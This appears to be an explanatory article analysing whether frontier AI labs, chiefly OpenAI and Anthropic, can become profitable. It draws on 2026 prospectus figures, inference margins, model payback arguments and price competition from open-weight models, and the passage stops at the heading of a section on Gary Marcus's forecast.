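# Can frontier AI labs become profitable?

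## What the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. The two best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both buy enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and the data-centre capacity to run them, and must commit to much of it before they know how much money the resulting models will bring in. Their sales and costs have both grown very fast, and company leaders, investors and critics disagree on whether sales can permanently overtake costs.

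Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders debating the labs' profitability relied mostly on leaks. On 26 October Anthropic published a prospectus, the disclosure document that a US company must file before it sells shares to the public, and on 2 November it added third-quarter results. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83.00 each, or about $93.5bn in total. OpenAI is still private, and the public learns its quarterly figures from reporters who have seen what it tells investors. Anthropic's figures are therefore more reliable, although its 2026 statements are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

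### From revenue to cash

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use, which it prices by the token, roughly a word or part of one. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts metered use at 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%. OpenAI also sells both, and it has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026.

The first cost to subtract from revenue is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users and grows with use. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after inference and the other direct costs of serving customers. A lab can have a healthy gross margin and still lose a great deal of money, because it must also pay for training (the computing that produces a model before anyone can buy it), researchers, sales and administration. Operating profit or loss is revenue minus all these costs.

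Net profit or loss is what remains after also counting interest, taxes and changes in the value of securities the company has issued.

A company's expenses in a given year can differ from the cash it spends. Pay in shares is an expense that uses no cash. A company pays for a chip at once but records the cost gradually as depreciation, which spreads an asset's price over its expected useful life. Spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres is called capital expenditure, or capex. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, the money a company generates without borrowing or selling shares.

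### Anthropic's 2026 quarters

The table takes its prospectus figures from Rijo and Sacra, and its margins from two Fortune articles by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first-quarter operating loss and compute expense come from subtracting later quarters from half-year and nine-month totals.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
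|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | about $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Operating result | about −$1.7bn | +$974m | −$567m |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Revenue divided by compute expense | about 1.4 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

The adjusted operating margin is operating profit, excluding certain items, as a share of revenue. Anthropic excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions.

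Anthropic has little record of profitability. Only one of its last seven quarters was profitable, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But its losses are much smaller relative to revenue than they were in 2025. That year it had an operating loss of more than $8bn on revenue of about $4.6bn, or more than $1.70 for every dollar of sales, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Over the first nine months of 2026, the operating loss was $1.26bn on revenue of $33.2bn, or about four cents per dollar.

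In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4bn but expenses rose by $6.9bn, and the profit disappeared. Anthropic gave two main reasons. It had spent $5.0bn on compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It had also booked $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

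It is reasonable to exclude the donation charge, which turns the quarter's operating loss into a profit of about $1.4bn. Excluding the full $5.0bn spent on short-term capacity as well would give a profit of more than $6bn, but that would be an overstatement. Anthropic would have had to pay something for those chips under any contract, so only the premium over long-term prices is the cost of buying late. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, a figure used purely for illustration, the premium would be about $1.7bn, which is still three times the operating loss.

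Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute expense that quarter. The company expects to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open, but a lab whose demand keeps growing faster than its contracted capacity will keep renting at short notice and paying a premium.

### Compute efficiency and cash

The last row of the table shows revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that this ratio rose from below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In about six months, Anthropic's revenue went from less than it spent on compute and infrastructure to about twice that spending.

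The compute in this ratio includes training and research as well as serving customers, so the ratio is not a gross margin. (The next section covers what a model earns on inference alone.) Breaking even takes a ratio above 1.0, because there are other expenses to cover. In the third quarter Anthropic's expenses other than compute came to about $7.7bn, or 45% of revenue, so it needed about $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even, and it got $1.72. In the second quarter it needed about $1.77 and easily exceeded that.

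Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its operating result. Tully counts $3.93bn of cash from operations in the first half of 2026 and $482m of capex, which leaves free cash flow of about $3.45bn. Sacra puts cash from operations at $6.6bn for the first nine months, so roughly $2.7bn came in during the third quarter, when Anthropic reported an operating loss. Most of the difference between that quarter's cash flow and its loss comes from the share pay and the donation charge, about $3.0bn of expenses that took no cash out of the company.

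Anthropic's capex has been low because it has mostly rented its computing, which counts as an operating expense. It now plans to buy some of its own chips and equipment, which will reduce free cash flow before it reduces operating profit. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research quoted by MarketWatch, thought the company had used capital efficiently so far but that this shift would test it.

### The $104bn net loss

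Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104bn, three times its revenue. About $94bn of that was an accounting charge on financing agreements, mainly convertible notes.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do those shares, and the company has to record a larger liability. It reports the increase as a loss, even though no money has moved. Anthropic recorded such a loss after investors raised their valuation of it from $380bn in February 2026 to $965bn in May. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when $34bn of a $42bn net loss came from this kind of increase, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

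The charge reflects a real cost to existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink as noteholders get stock at a price well below its current value. It does not affect whether Claude earns more than it costs to build and run. Without the charge, the net loss is roughly $10bn, of which only $1.26bn is operating loss. The rest, like the charge, came from non-operating items.

Two accurate descriptions of Anthropic, published within a week of each other, conflicted because they used different measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic was profitable, based on its positive cash flow and the $131bn it still held of the $141bn it had raised. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) called profit "still elusive", based on the net result. The operating result bears most directly on whether frontier labs can become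 profitable, and by that measure Anthropic was slightly below break-even.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI is far from break-even. Ed Zitron, a writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises the accounts, which show revenue of $13.07bn, costs of $34bn, an operating loss of $20.92bn and a net loss of $60.4bn. Here too, most of the net loss came from items outside the operating loss. Close to half of the $34bn went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

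*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the best figures for 2026, which the Wall Street Journal took from investor documents. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7bn in the second quarter to about $10bn in the third. Its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1bn to $10.9bn, but its adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109%.

A lab's loss can grow while its margin improves if revenue grows faster than the loss. OpenAI lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Future profitability depends on the cost of extra revenue. Between the two quarters OpenAI added about $3.3bn of revenue and about $4.1bn of adjusted costs, or $1.24 of new cost for each new dollar of revenue. If that ratio held, the margin would keep improving towards about −24% but never reach zero. One quarter is not enough to establish the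 ratio, since a lab that spends on training ahead of sales will look worse in some quarters than in others. But OpenAI has to get the figure below a dollar before growth can shrink its losses. Over the same period, Anthropic added about 95 cents of adjusted costs for each new dollar of revenue, despite its expensive short-term compute.

OpenAI's adjusted loss also excludes pay in shares. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界 that relays the Journal's account, puts that pay at $2.6bn for the third quarter. Including it brings the loss to about $13.5bn, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue, compared with an operating loss of $1.60 per dollar in 2025. OpenAI has improved, but much less than Anthropic. These figures don't measure cash spent, because they include some non-cash costs and do not yet include some payments for equipment.

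### The $20bn that went missing

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's run-rate revenue seemed to drop by $20bn in nine days. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $4.2bn in September has a run rate of about $50bn, even if it sold only $10bn in the whole quarter and has never earned $50bn in a year. A fast-growing company's run rate is always higher than the annual revenue in its accounts, and it becomes actual revenue only if sales continue at that level.

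On 29 September the news site Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly $70bn. On 8 October the Financial Times, citing investor documents, put it at about $50bn as of the end of September. *OpenAI年化收入口径分歧* (2026), a Chinese news report by 观点新媒体, explains that the higher figure was gross and the lower one net. The two differ in how they count sales through partners, such as cloud providers that resell access to the company's models.

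In a hypothetical sale, a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model, and the provider passes $70 on to the lab. The lab records $100 of revenue and $30 of cost under gross counting, or $70 of revenue under net counting. If the lab's own costs are $60, it makes $10 either way, but its margin is 10% under gross counting and 14% under net counting.

Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) traces the earlier $70bn figure for OpenAI to investors' attempts to compare the two companies. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that OpenAI had given investors that figure,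 whereas Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, referred only to earlier reports.

Comparing OpenAI's $10bn quarter with Anthropic's $17bn therefore overstates the gap in sales. If counting partner sales gross raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue by the same proportion as its run rate, revenue would be about $14bn and the adjusted margin about −78%. This conversion is rough because partner sales may have been a different share of revenue earlier in the quarter. The loss in dollars would be the same either way, so it is the safer comparison. With share pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5bn on operations in a quarter when Anthropic lost $0.6bn.

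### What adjusted figures hide and clarify

Anthropic's adjusted figures for the third quarter are useful, even though such figures have a poor reputation, partly because the company reporting them chooses what to leave out. The unadjusted margin fell by 11 percentage points, from 8% to −3%, while the adjusted margin fell by four. The adjusted margin still includes the $5.0bn of short-term compute, so its smaller drop is the better guide to how expensive computing affected the business. Much of the seven-point difference came from the donation charge.

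Leaving share pay out of the adjusted margin is harder to justify, because researchers accept stock in place of salary. If the stock were worthless, a lab would have to pay them in cash or lose them. Shareholders bear the cost, since their stakes shrink as the company issues more shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives Anthropic's share pay for the third quarter as $1.07bn, which is modest against $17bn of revenue. But at the end of September, Anthropic also had $32.3bn of share pay that it had granted but not yet recorded as an expense, almost as much as its revenue for the first nine months of the year. That expense will reduce operating profit over the coming years, but the adjusted margin will exclude it.

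## Whether a model earns back what it cost

A company-wide result combines revenue from existing models with spending on future ones. OpenAI could be losing money because its answers cost more to produce than customers pay for them, in which case growth makes the loss bigger. Or it could earn a surplus on its answers and spend more than that on the next model, in which case the loss is an investment that may pay off. Telling these apart requires knowing what inference costs, and then whether a model's surplus covers its development cost before a newer model replaces it.

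### What it costs to serve Anthropic's customers

Estimates of Anthropic's margin range from about 44% to 85%, largely because they subtract different costs. The low figure comes from a June PitchBook report, *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026). It takes a projection that Anthropic would spend 56 cents on compute per dollar of second-quarter revenue, and treats the other 44 cents as gross profit. But the matching first-quarter figure, 71 cents, roughly equals Anthropic's total compute spending per dollar of revenue, including training. The method therefore subtracts from current revenue the cost of training models that customers aren't using yet.

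The high figure appeared in October, in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The 85% can't be the margin after all compute costs, because compute took 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third. If it is the margin on inference alone, running the models cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and training and research made up most of the remaining compute costs. It might also exclude some inference, such as free use, so it is best treated as an upper estimate. An investment memo by Galileo Research (2026) cites an intermediate estimate from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, who put Anthropic's inference margin at over 70% in the spring of 2026, up from 38%.

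Anthropic's accounts allow a firmer test without these estimates. If every chip it paid for in the third quarter had served customers and none had been used for training, inference would have cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that 48% of first-half sales went through cloud marketplaces. If the marketplaces kept 30% of that money (a made-up share), they would take another 14 cents, and Anthropic would still have 28 cents of each dollar left.

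Anthropic's customers as a group pay more than it costs to serve them. Nobody could have shown this from the figures for late 2025, when the total compute bill was larger than revenue. Some customers may still cost more than they pay. Rolfes guessed that margins were 15% to 25% on heavy users who connect their own software to Claude, and over 60% on light subscribers.

### OpenAI's free users

OpenAI's margin depends heavily on whether the cost of serving free users is included. Fortune (2025) cited a report that the company's "compute margin" had reached 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024. This internal measure subtracts from revenue only the cost of running models for paying users.

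The table shows the 2025 margin after subtracting the costs in each row and all the rows above it. The estimates come from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| OpenAI, 2025 | Cost | Left from $13.1bn of revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | $4.5bn | $8.6bn | 66% |
| Inference for free users | about $4.3bn | $4.3bn | 33% |
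| Microsoft's share of revenue, at 20% | $2.6bn | $1.7bn | 13% |
| Compute for research and training | $8.3bn | −$6.6bn | −50% |

The Microsoft row is rough. Neither company has confirmed the 20% rate, and Microsoft passes some revenue back to OpenAI.

The 66% figure shows that paying customers cover their own costs. The 33% figure is more useful for judging the company, because free use is OpenAI's main form of advertising. Without it, OpenAI would have fewer subscribers and nobody to show advertisements to.

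The margin has probably risen since. Sacra's profile of OpenAI gives a projection of $14.1bn in inference costs for 2026, and OpenAI took in about $22.4bn in the first nine months alone. Unless inference has cost far more than projected, the full-year margin should be well above 33%.

A rising average margin doesn't necessarily mean that the newest models are getting cheaper to run, though. FutureSearch, a research company, predicted that margins on metered use would stay above 50% through 2025. It later found that the average margin had stayed above 50% but the margin on frontier models had not. Customers had shifted towards older, cheaper models and enterprise deals, which raised the average.

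### The argument from open-weight prices

Before outsiders could read the labs' financial accounts, they often estimated serving costs from the price of open-weight models, which any firm can download and run. This argument is common on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. An independent host rents chips, runs such a model and sells the tokens. It has many rivals and no training to pay for, so it presumably charges only a little more than its costs. Serving a model of that size should therefore cost no more than the host's price.

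Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. If hosts charged a hypothetical $3 for an open-weight model that needed the same computing, Anthropic's cost would be at most $3 and its margin at least 85%.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption of "the same computing". The labs don't publish the size of their models, and if Opus needed three times as much computing per token, the guaranteed margin would drop to 55%. The hosts may also be selling below cost to win customers, in which case their price isn't an upper limit on the cost of computing. The argument also covers only metered sales at list price, so it leaves out free users, subscribers who use far more than their flat fee would buy, and chips that sit idle outside peak hours. Anthropic's accounts fit the argument's conclusion, but someone who relied on it in 2025 would have badly overestimated OpenAI's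 overall margin.

### Amodei's model-by-model accounts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case that models pay for themselves. He made it in 2025 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, in conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison. In his example, which Dubach quotes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a lab spends $100m training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200m in 2024. The lab also spends $1bn in 2024 training a successor, so it loses $800m that year even though the first model brought in twice what it cost to train.

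In general terms, let *C* be the cost of the old model. It returns *r* times its cost over the following year, while its successor costs *g* times as much as it did. Then:

result for the year = *rC* − *gC* = (*r* − *g*) × *C*

In Amodei's example *r* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the result is −8 times $100m, a loss of $800m. If the pattern continued for another year, the $1bn model would bring in $2bn and its successor would cost $10bn. The loss would grow tenfold to $8bn, even though each model brought in twice what it cost.

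The lab becomes profitable once *g* falls below *r*. Suppose it follows the $10bn model with another $10bn model. It then takes in $20bn and makes a $10bn profit, more than its earlier losses combined ($8.9bn).

The $200m in the example is revenue, however, and only what remains after serving costs can go towards the training cost. When revenue is twice the training cost, *r* is twice the gross margin. At an 85% margin *r* is 1.7, and at 50% it is 1.0, so the model breaks even. At OpenAI's 33% it is about 0.66, and the model loses about a third of its training cost. Paying the staff who sell and support the model lowers *r* further.

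The argument also depends on the next model doing as well as the last. Because each model costs ten times as much as the one before, a loss on one can wipe out the surplus from all the earlier ones. In the example, the first two models earn a combined surplus of $1.1bn, which would be lost if the $10bn model fell 11% short of recovering its cost.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei expected AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one to two years, but was unsure how soon the revenue would follow. He said it might take one or two years, or possibly five, although he doubted it would take that long. As an example of such a delay, he cited COVID-19 vaccines, which took about a year and a half to reach most people after they were developed. He warned that building data centres very fast could therefore be "ruinous" if a lab's forecast was even slightly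 off.

A lab can't simply choose a low *g*. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If a lab stopped training, its margins would improve for a few months, but its product would then become outdated.

### GPT-5's four months on the market

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They put revenue at about $6bn and the cost of inference, including for free users, at about $4bn. That left a gross profit of around $2bn, a margin of about 30% (plausible range 25% to 45%). After paying for marketing, administration and the staff who run and sell its products, OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs and Microsoft's share.

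They then compared the $2bn with the roughly $5bn OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch, which puts Amodei's *r* at about 0.4. GPT-5 would have needed ten months at the same monthly profit to recover the $5bn. Even an 85% margin would have produced only $5.1bn, so the short time on the market reduced the return as much as the cost of inference did.

The choice of four months of research is arbitrary, as the study acknowledges. Work on earlier models also contributed to GPT-5, which makes $5bn too low, and some of the spending will benefit later models, which makes it too high. Sevilla and colleagues also tried a longer window that took in the successor GPT-5.2 up to February 2026, and got about $4bn of gross profit against more than $7bn of research. The original January text, *Inside OpenAI's unit economics*, had put the gross margin at about 50%,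 and the team cut it in March after getting new information on inference costs. Neither margin was enough to recover the research. (Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.)

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 support this picture. If inference left a gross profit of about $4.3bn, an operating loss of $20.9bn implies about $25bn of other costs, nearly six times the gross profit.

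Anthropic's 2026 figures, by contrast, suggest that a generation of Claude models can recover the cost of its compute in one or two quarters. Its new models brought in at least $13.6bn in the third quarter. At a 50% margin, they would have left $6.8bn that quarter, and at 85% about $11.5bn. Anthropic spent about $8.9bn on all its compute, including inference, in the first half of the year, when it probably did most of the training for these models. The comparison is rough because it omits researchers' pay and any training done in 2025.

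In the second quarter, Anthropic did better than Amodei's argument requires. Revenue from its models on the market covered their inference, the training of their successors and all other running costs, with $974m left over.

### OpenAI's defence and its target dates

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in August 2025. He said OpenAI was profitable on inference and that "if we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company". The first claim holds for paying users, but the second does not fit the 2025 accounts. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15bn on research and development that year, including researchers' pay as well as training. Without that spending, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of about $6bn.

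OpenAI has also pushed back its own forecasts. In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company expected positive cash flow in 2029. By the spring of 2026 it did not expect positive free cash flow until after 2030, according to confidential documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Galileo Research summarises. The same documents show that the delay comes from OpenAI's plan to keep *g* high for longer. OpenAI projected training costs of $121bn in 2028, while Anthropic expected its own to peak at about $30bn.

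Such forecasts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In those documents, Anthropic projected that it would become profitable in 2028 or 2029, but within weeks it had its first quarterly operating profit of 2026.

### Ed Zitron's case

Ed Zitron argues that AI labs would not be good businesses even without training costs. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but every answer from a model uses computing power, so a lab's costs rise with its sales. Zitron thinks the labs obscure this by reporting run-rate revenue and margins they define themselves, and that they survive only while investors keep funding them.

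His strongest evidence comes from documents about OpenAI that he published in November 2025. According to them, OpenAI spent about $8.7bn on inference with Microsoft in the first nine months of the year, and Microsoft received about $866m as its share of OpenAI's revenue. At a 20% share, that implies revenue of about $4.3bn, half of what OpenAI spent on inference.

The implied revenue was much too low. OpenAI's audited revenue for the full year was three times as much, and the company cannot have earned two-thirds of its annual revenue in the last three months. The inference figure is harder to dismiss. Spending in the first nine months nearly equals what Sevilla and colleagues estimate for all twelve. Even if it only continued at the same pace, the annual bill would have been $11.6bn and the gross margin about 11% rather than 33%. Some of that computing may have gone to research rather than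 to customers, which would explain the difference, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

Zitron's distrust of run-rate revenue has received less sympathy. A Hacker News commenter, simianwords, accused him of not understanding the measure but conceded that it has no official accounting definition. Zitron had reason to be suspicious, given the $20bn confusion over OpenAI's run rate.

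He has been less successful on Anthropic, whose reported profit he called a "swindle" in a post. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, linked to the post in September and added that the company would not put such claims in writing, but it did so in its prospectus a month later. Rolfes had warned in June that a leaked second-quarter operating profit of $559m left out share pay and might be a loss. The prospectus showed a larger profit even after deducting share pay.

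Rolfes also suspected that a temporary discount on computing rented from SpaceX had helped produce the profitable quarter, and this suspicion was better supported. Rolfes named the third quarter, when the full price applied, as the test. Compute took a larger share of revenue then than in the profitable quarter, though still less than in the first quarter. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, adds that Anthropic earned $1.1bn of interest on its cash in the first half, more than its operating loss. That income will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash, but this won't affect the operating result, which excludes interest.

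The 2026 figures show that Anthropic has served customers for less than they pay and has covered its training costs out of sales, though the latter for only one quarter so far. This contradicts the general claim that a frontier lab cannot do one or the other. Much of Zitron's case still fits OpenAI, which in the third quarter was adding costs faster than revenue and had not yet shown that any of its models had earned back its development cost.

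## Prices, competitors and customers

A lab whose costs stay the same can still lose its margin if competitors force it to cut prices. The price of any given level of AI capability falls several-fold each year. Yet Anthropic's customers spent about twelve times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

### Why bills grow while prices fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly AI prices fell from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a standard test on each model by multiplying its token prices by the number of tokens it used. Then they estimated how that cost changed over time for models with equal scores. Among the best-value models, it fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and about twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. The 90% range for the science questions is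 wide, from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a similar rate of decline, very roughly five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a hard mathematics test in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI warns that tests may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on tests than in general use.

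However, few customers settle for last year's capability at a lower price. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model cost between 3 and 18 times more each year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the best model uses a hundred times as much, the bill rises tenfold.

Agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, push bills up further. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mostly because an agent resends the whole history of its work to the model at every step.

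Labs charge much less for text that a model has already processed, and these discounts can matter more than the list price. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens of text. That is only 250,000 tokens of new text, but the model processes all the earlier text again at each step, for a total of 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 6.4 million tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, reports that OpenAI's newest flagship costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $10, and $0.40 per million for repeated text, down from $1. The input cost of the 50-step task would fall from about $8.60 to $4.45, or by nearly half, although the list price fell by only a fifth.

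The number of tokens per task also varies. Bai and colleagues found that one run at a problem could use 30 times as many tokens as another, and that the costliest runs were no more accurate than mid-priced ones. Customers therefore can't easily predict what a job will cost, and a lab can win business by making its model finish in fewer steps. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor on a test of professional work at under a third of the cost (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

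### List prices and the 2026 cuts

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Compared with predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 20% lower |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 20% lower |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | unchanged since GPT-6 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | 50% lower |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | at least 50% lower |

OpenAI reduced prices every month from July to November 2026. In July it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Prices on Select Models to Make High-Volume Work Economical* (2026). In August it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). It then released new versions of Sol and Luna at half the old price or less in September, a half-price Terra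 in October, and the cheaper Astra in November. Luna's input price fell from $1 to $0.10 in about two months.

Prices for the best models have held up much better. In *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, Tunguz (2026) observed in May that flagship prices had dropped and then started rising again. The autumn cuts reversed some of that rise, but the best models still cost 80 times as much per token as Luna. Labs have the most pricing power for work that few competitors can do.

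A price cut leaves a lab's margin unchanged if its costs have fallen equally fast. OpenAI said cheaper inference had made its September price cuts possible (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The Chinese business outlet Yicai thought competition from open-weight models had made OpenAI's pricing more aggressive since 2025 (Yicai, 2026, *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半*). Both factors may have contributed. OpenAI's adjusted margin improved in the third quarter despite the cuts, so the gains from higher sales and cheaper computing must have at least offset the lower prices.

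Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600m, according to Nolan's report on the prospectus. Without them, revenue would have grown by $6.0bn instead of $5.4bn. The difference is slightly more than the third quarter's $567m operating loss, so Anthropic would have broken even at the old prices if customers had used Claude just as much. They probably would have used it less. Some were already looking for cheaper alternatives, which helped OpenAI win business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 金融界.

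### How open-weight models limit prices

Independent hosts sell access to open-weight models for little more than the cost of running them, so a frontier lab can charge a premium only for what its own model does better.

Suppose an open-weight model costs $1 per task and fails 20% of the time, while a frontier model fails 15% of the time. If each failure costs $60 of an engineer's time, the frontier model saves an average of $3 per task, so the customer should pay up to $4 per task for it. If each failure costs only 60 cents, the frontier model saves an average of three cents, and the customer should pay no more than $1.03. Frontier labs can therefore lose most of the simple, high-volume work and still charge a large premium for difficult work.

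That premium depends on how far ahead the labs stay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has risen and fallen over the years without clearly shrinking, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024.

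Most of a model's sales come in its first six months, so a lead of two or three months is short. It gives a lab perhaps half of the model's commercial life before customers can get something equally good for little more than the cost of computing.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warned in August that models would become a commodity if open ones stayed close enough to the labs' own at a fraction of the price, which would be disastrous for the labs' margins. They dismissed the panic over DeepSeek's R1, which in their view did almost no paid work, but thought Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's third quarter is an early test, because both models were competing with it for much of that time. Its revenue grew 47%, down from 144% the quarter before.

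Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight. But OpenRouter makes switching between models easy, so its customers probably care more about price than most. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open-weight models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because they were harder to deploy and maintain.

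### DeepSeek and the Chinese price war

China's price war started in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens. Within weeks, ByteDance and Alibaba cut some prices by more than 90%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

DeepSeek brought the same approach to the world market in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Nvidia lost almost $600bn of market value in a day because investors feared that good AI would need far fewer chips.

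In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures showing that a price 27 times below OpenAI's could cover the cost of inference. Many people had assumed that it was selling at a loss. Over one day its chips cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, and the tokens they processed would have brought in $562,027 at R1's full price. DeepSeek reported this as a profit margin of 545% of cost, which is about 85% of revenue. It acknowledged that its real margin was much lower, because it gave away its app, discounted night-time use and charged less for its other main model. The figures also leave out the cost of training and staff.

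Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses showed heavy losses once all company costs were counted. Zhipu lost 2.4bn yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191m yuan, or about 12 yuan for every yuan of sales. MiniMax lost $512m on revenue of $53m in the first nine months of that year, although much of its loss was an accounting charge like Anthropic's. These accounts predate the stronger Chinese models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the labs' current finances, but they show that revenue at low prices had not yet covered the cost of developing the models.

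Chinese labs can keep undercutting American ones as long as investors or parent companies cover their losses, but there are signs that they want to charge more. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open-weight model. Other hosts can still sell a published model cheaply after its maker raises prices or goes bankrupt. But without new releases, the published model would soon fall behind, and the frontier labs would have less reason to cut their own prices.

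### Gary Marcus's forecast

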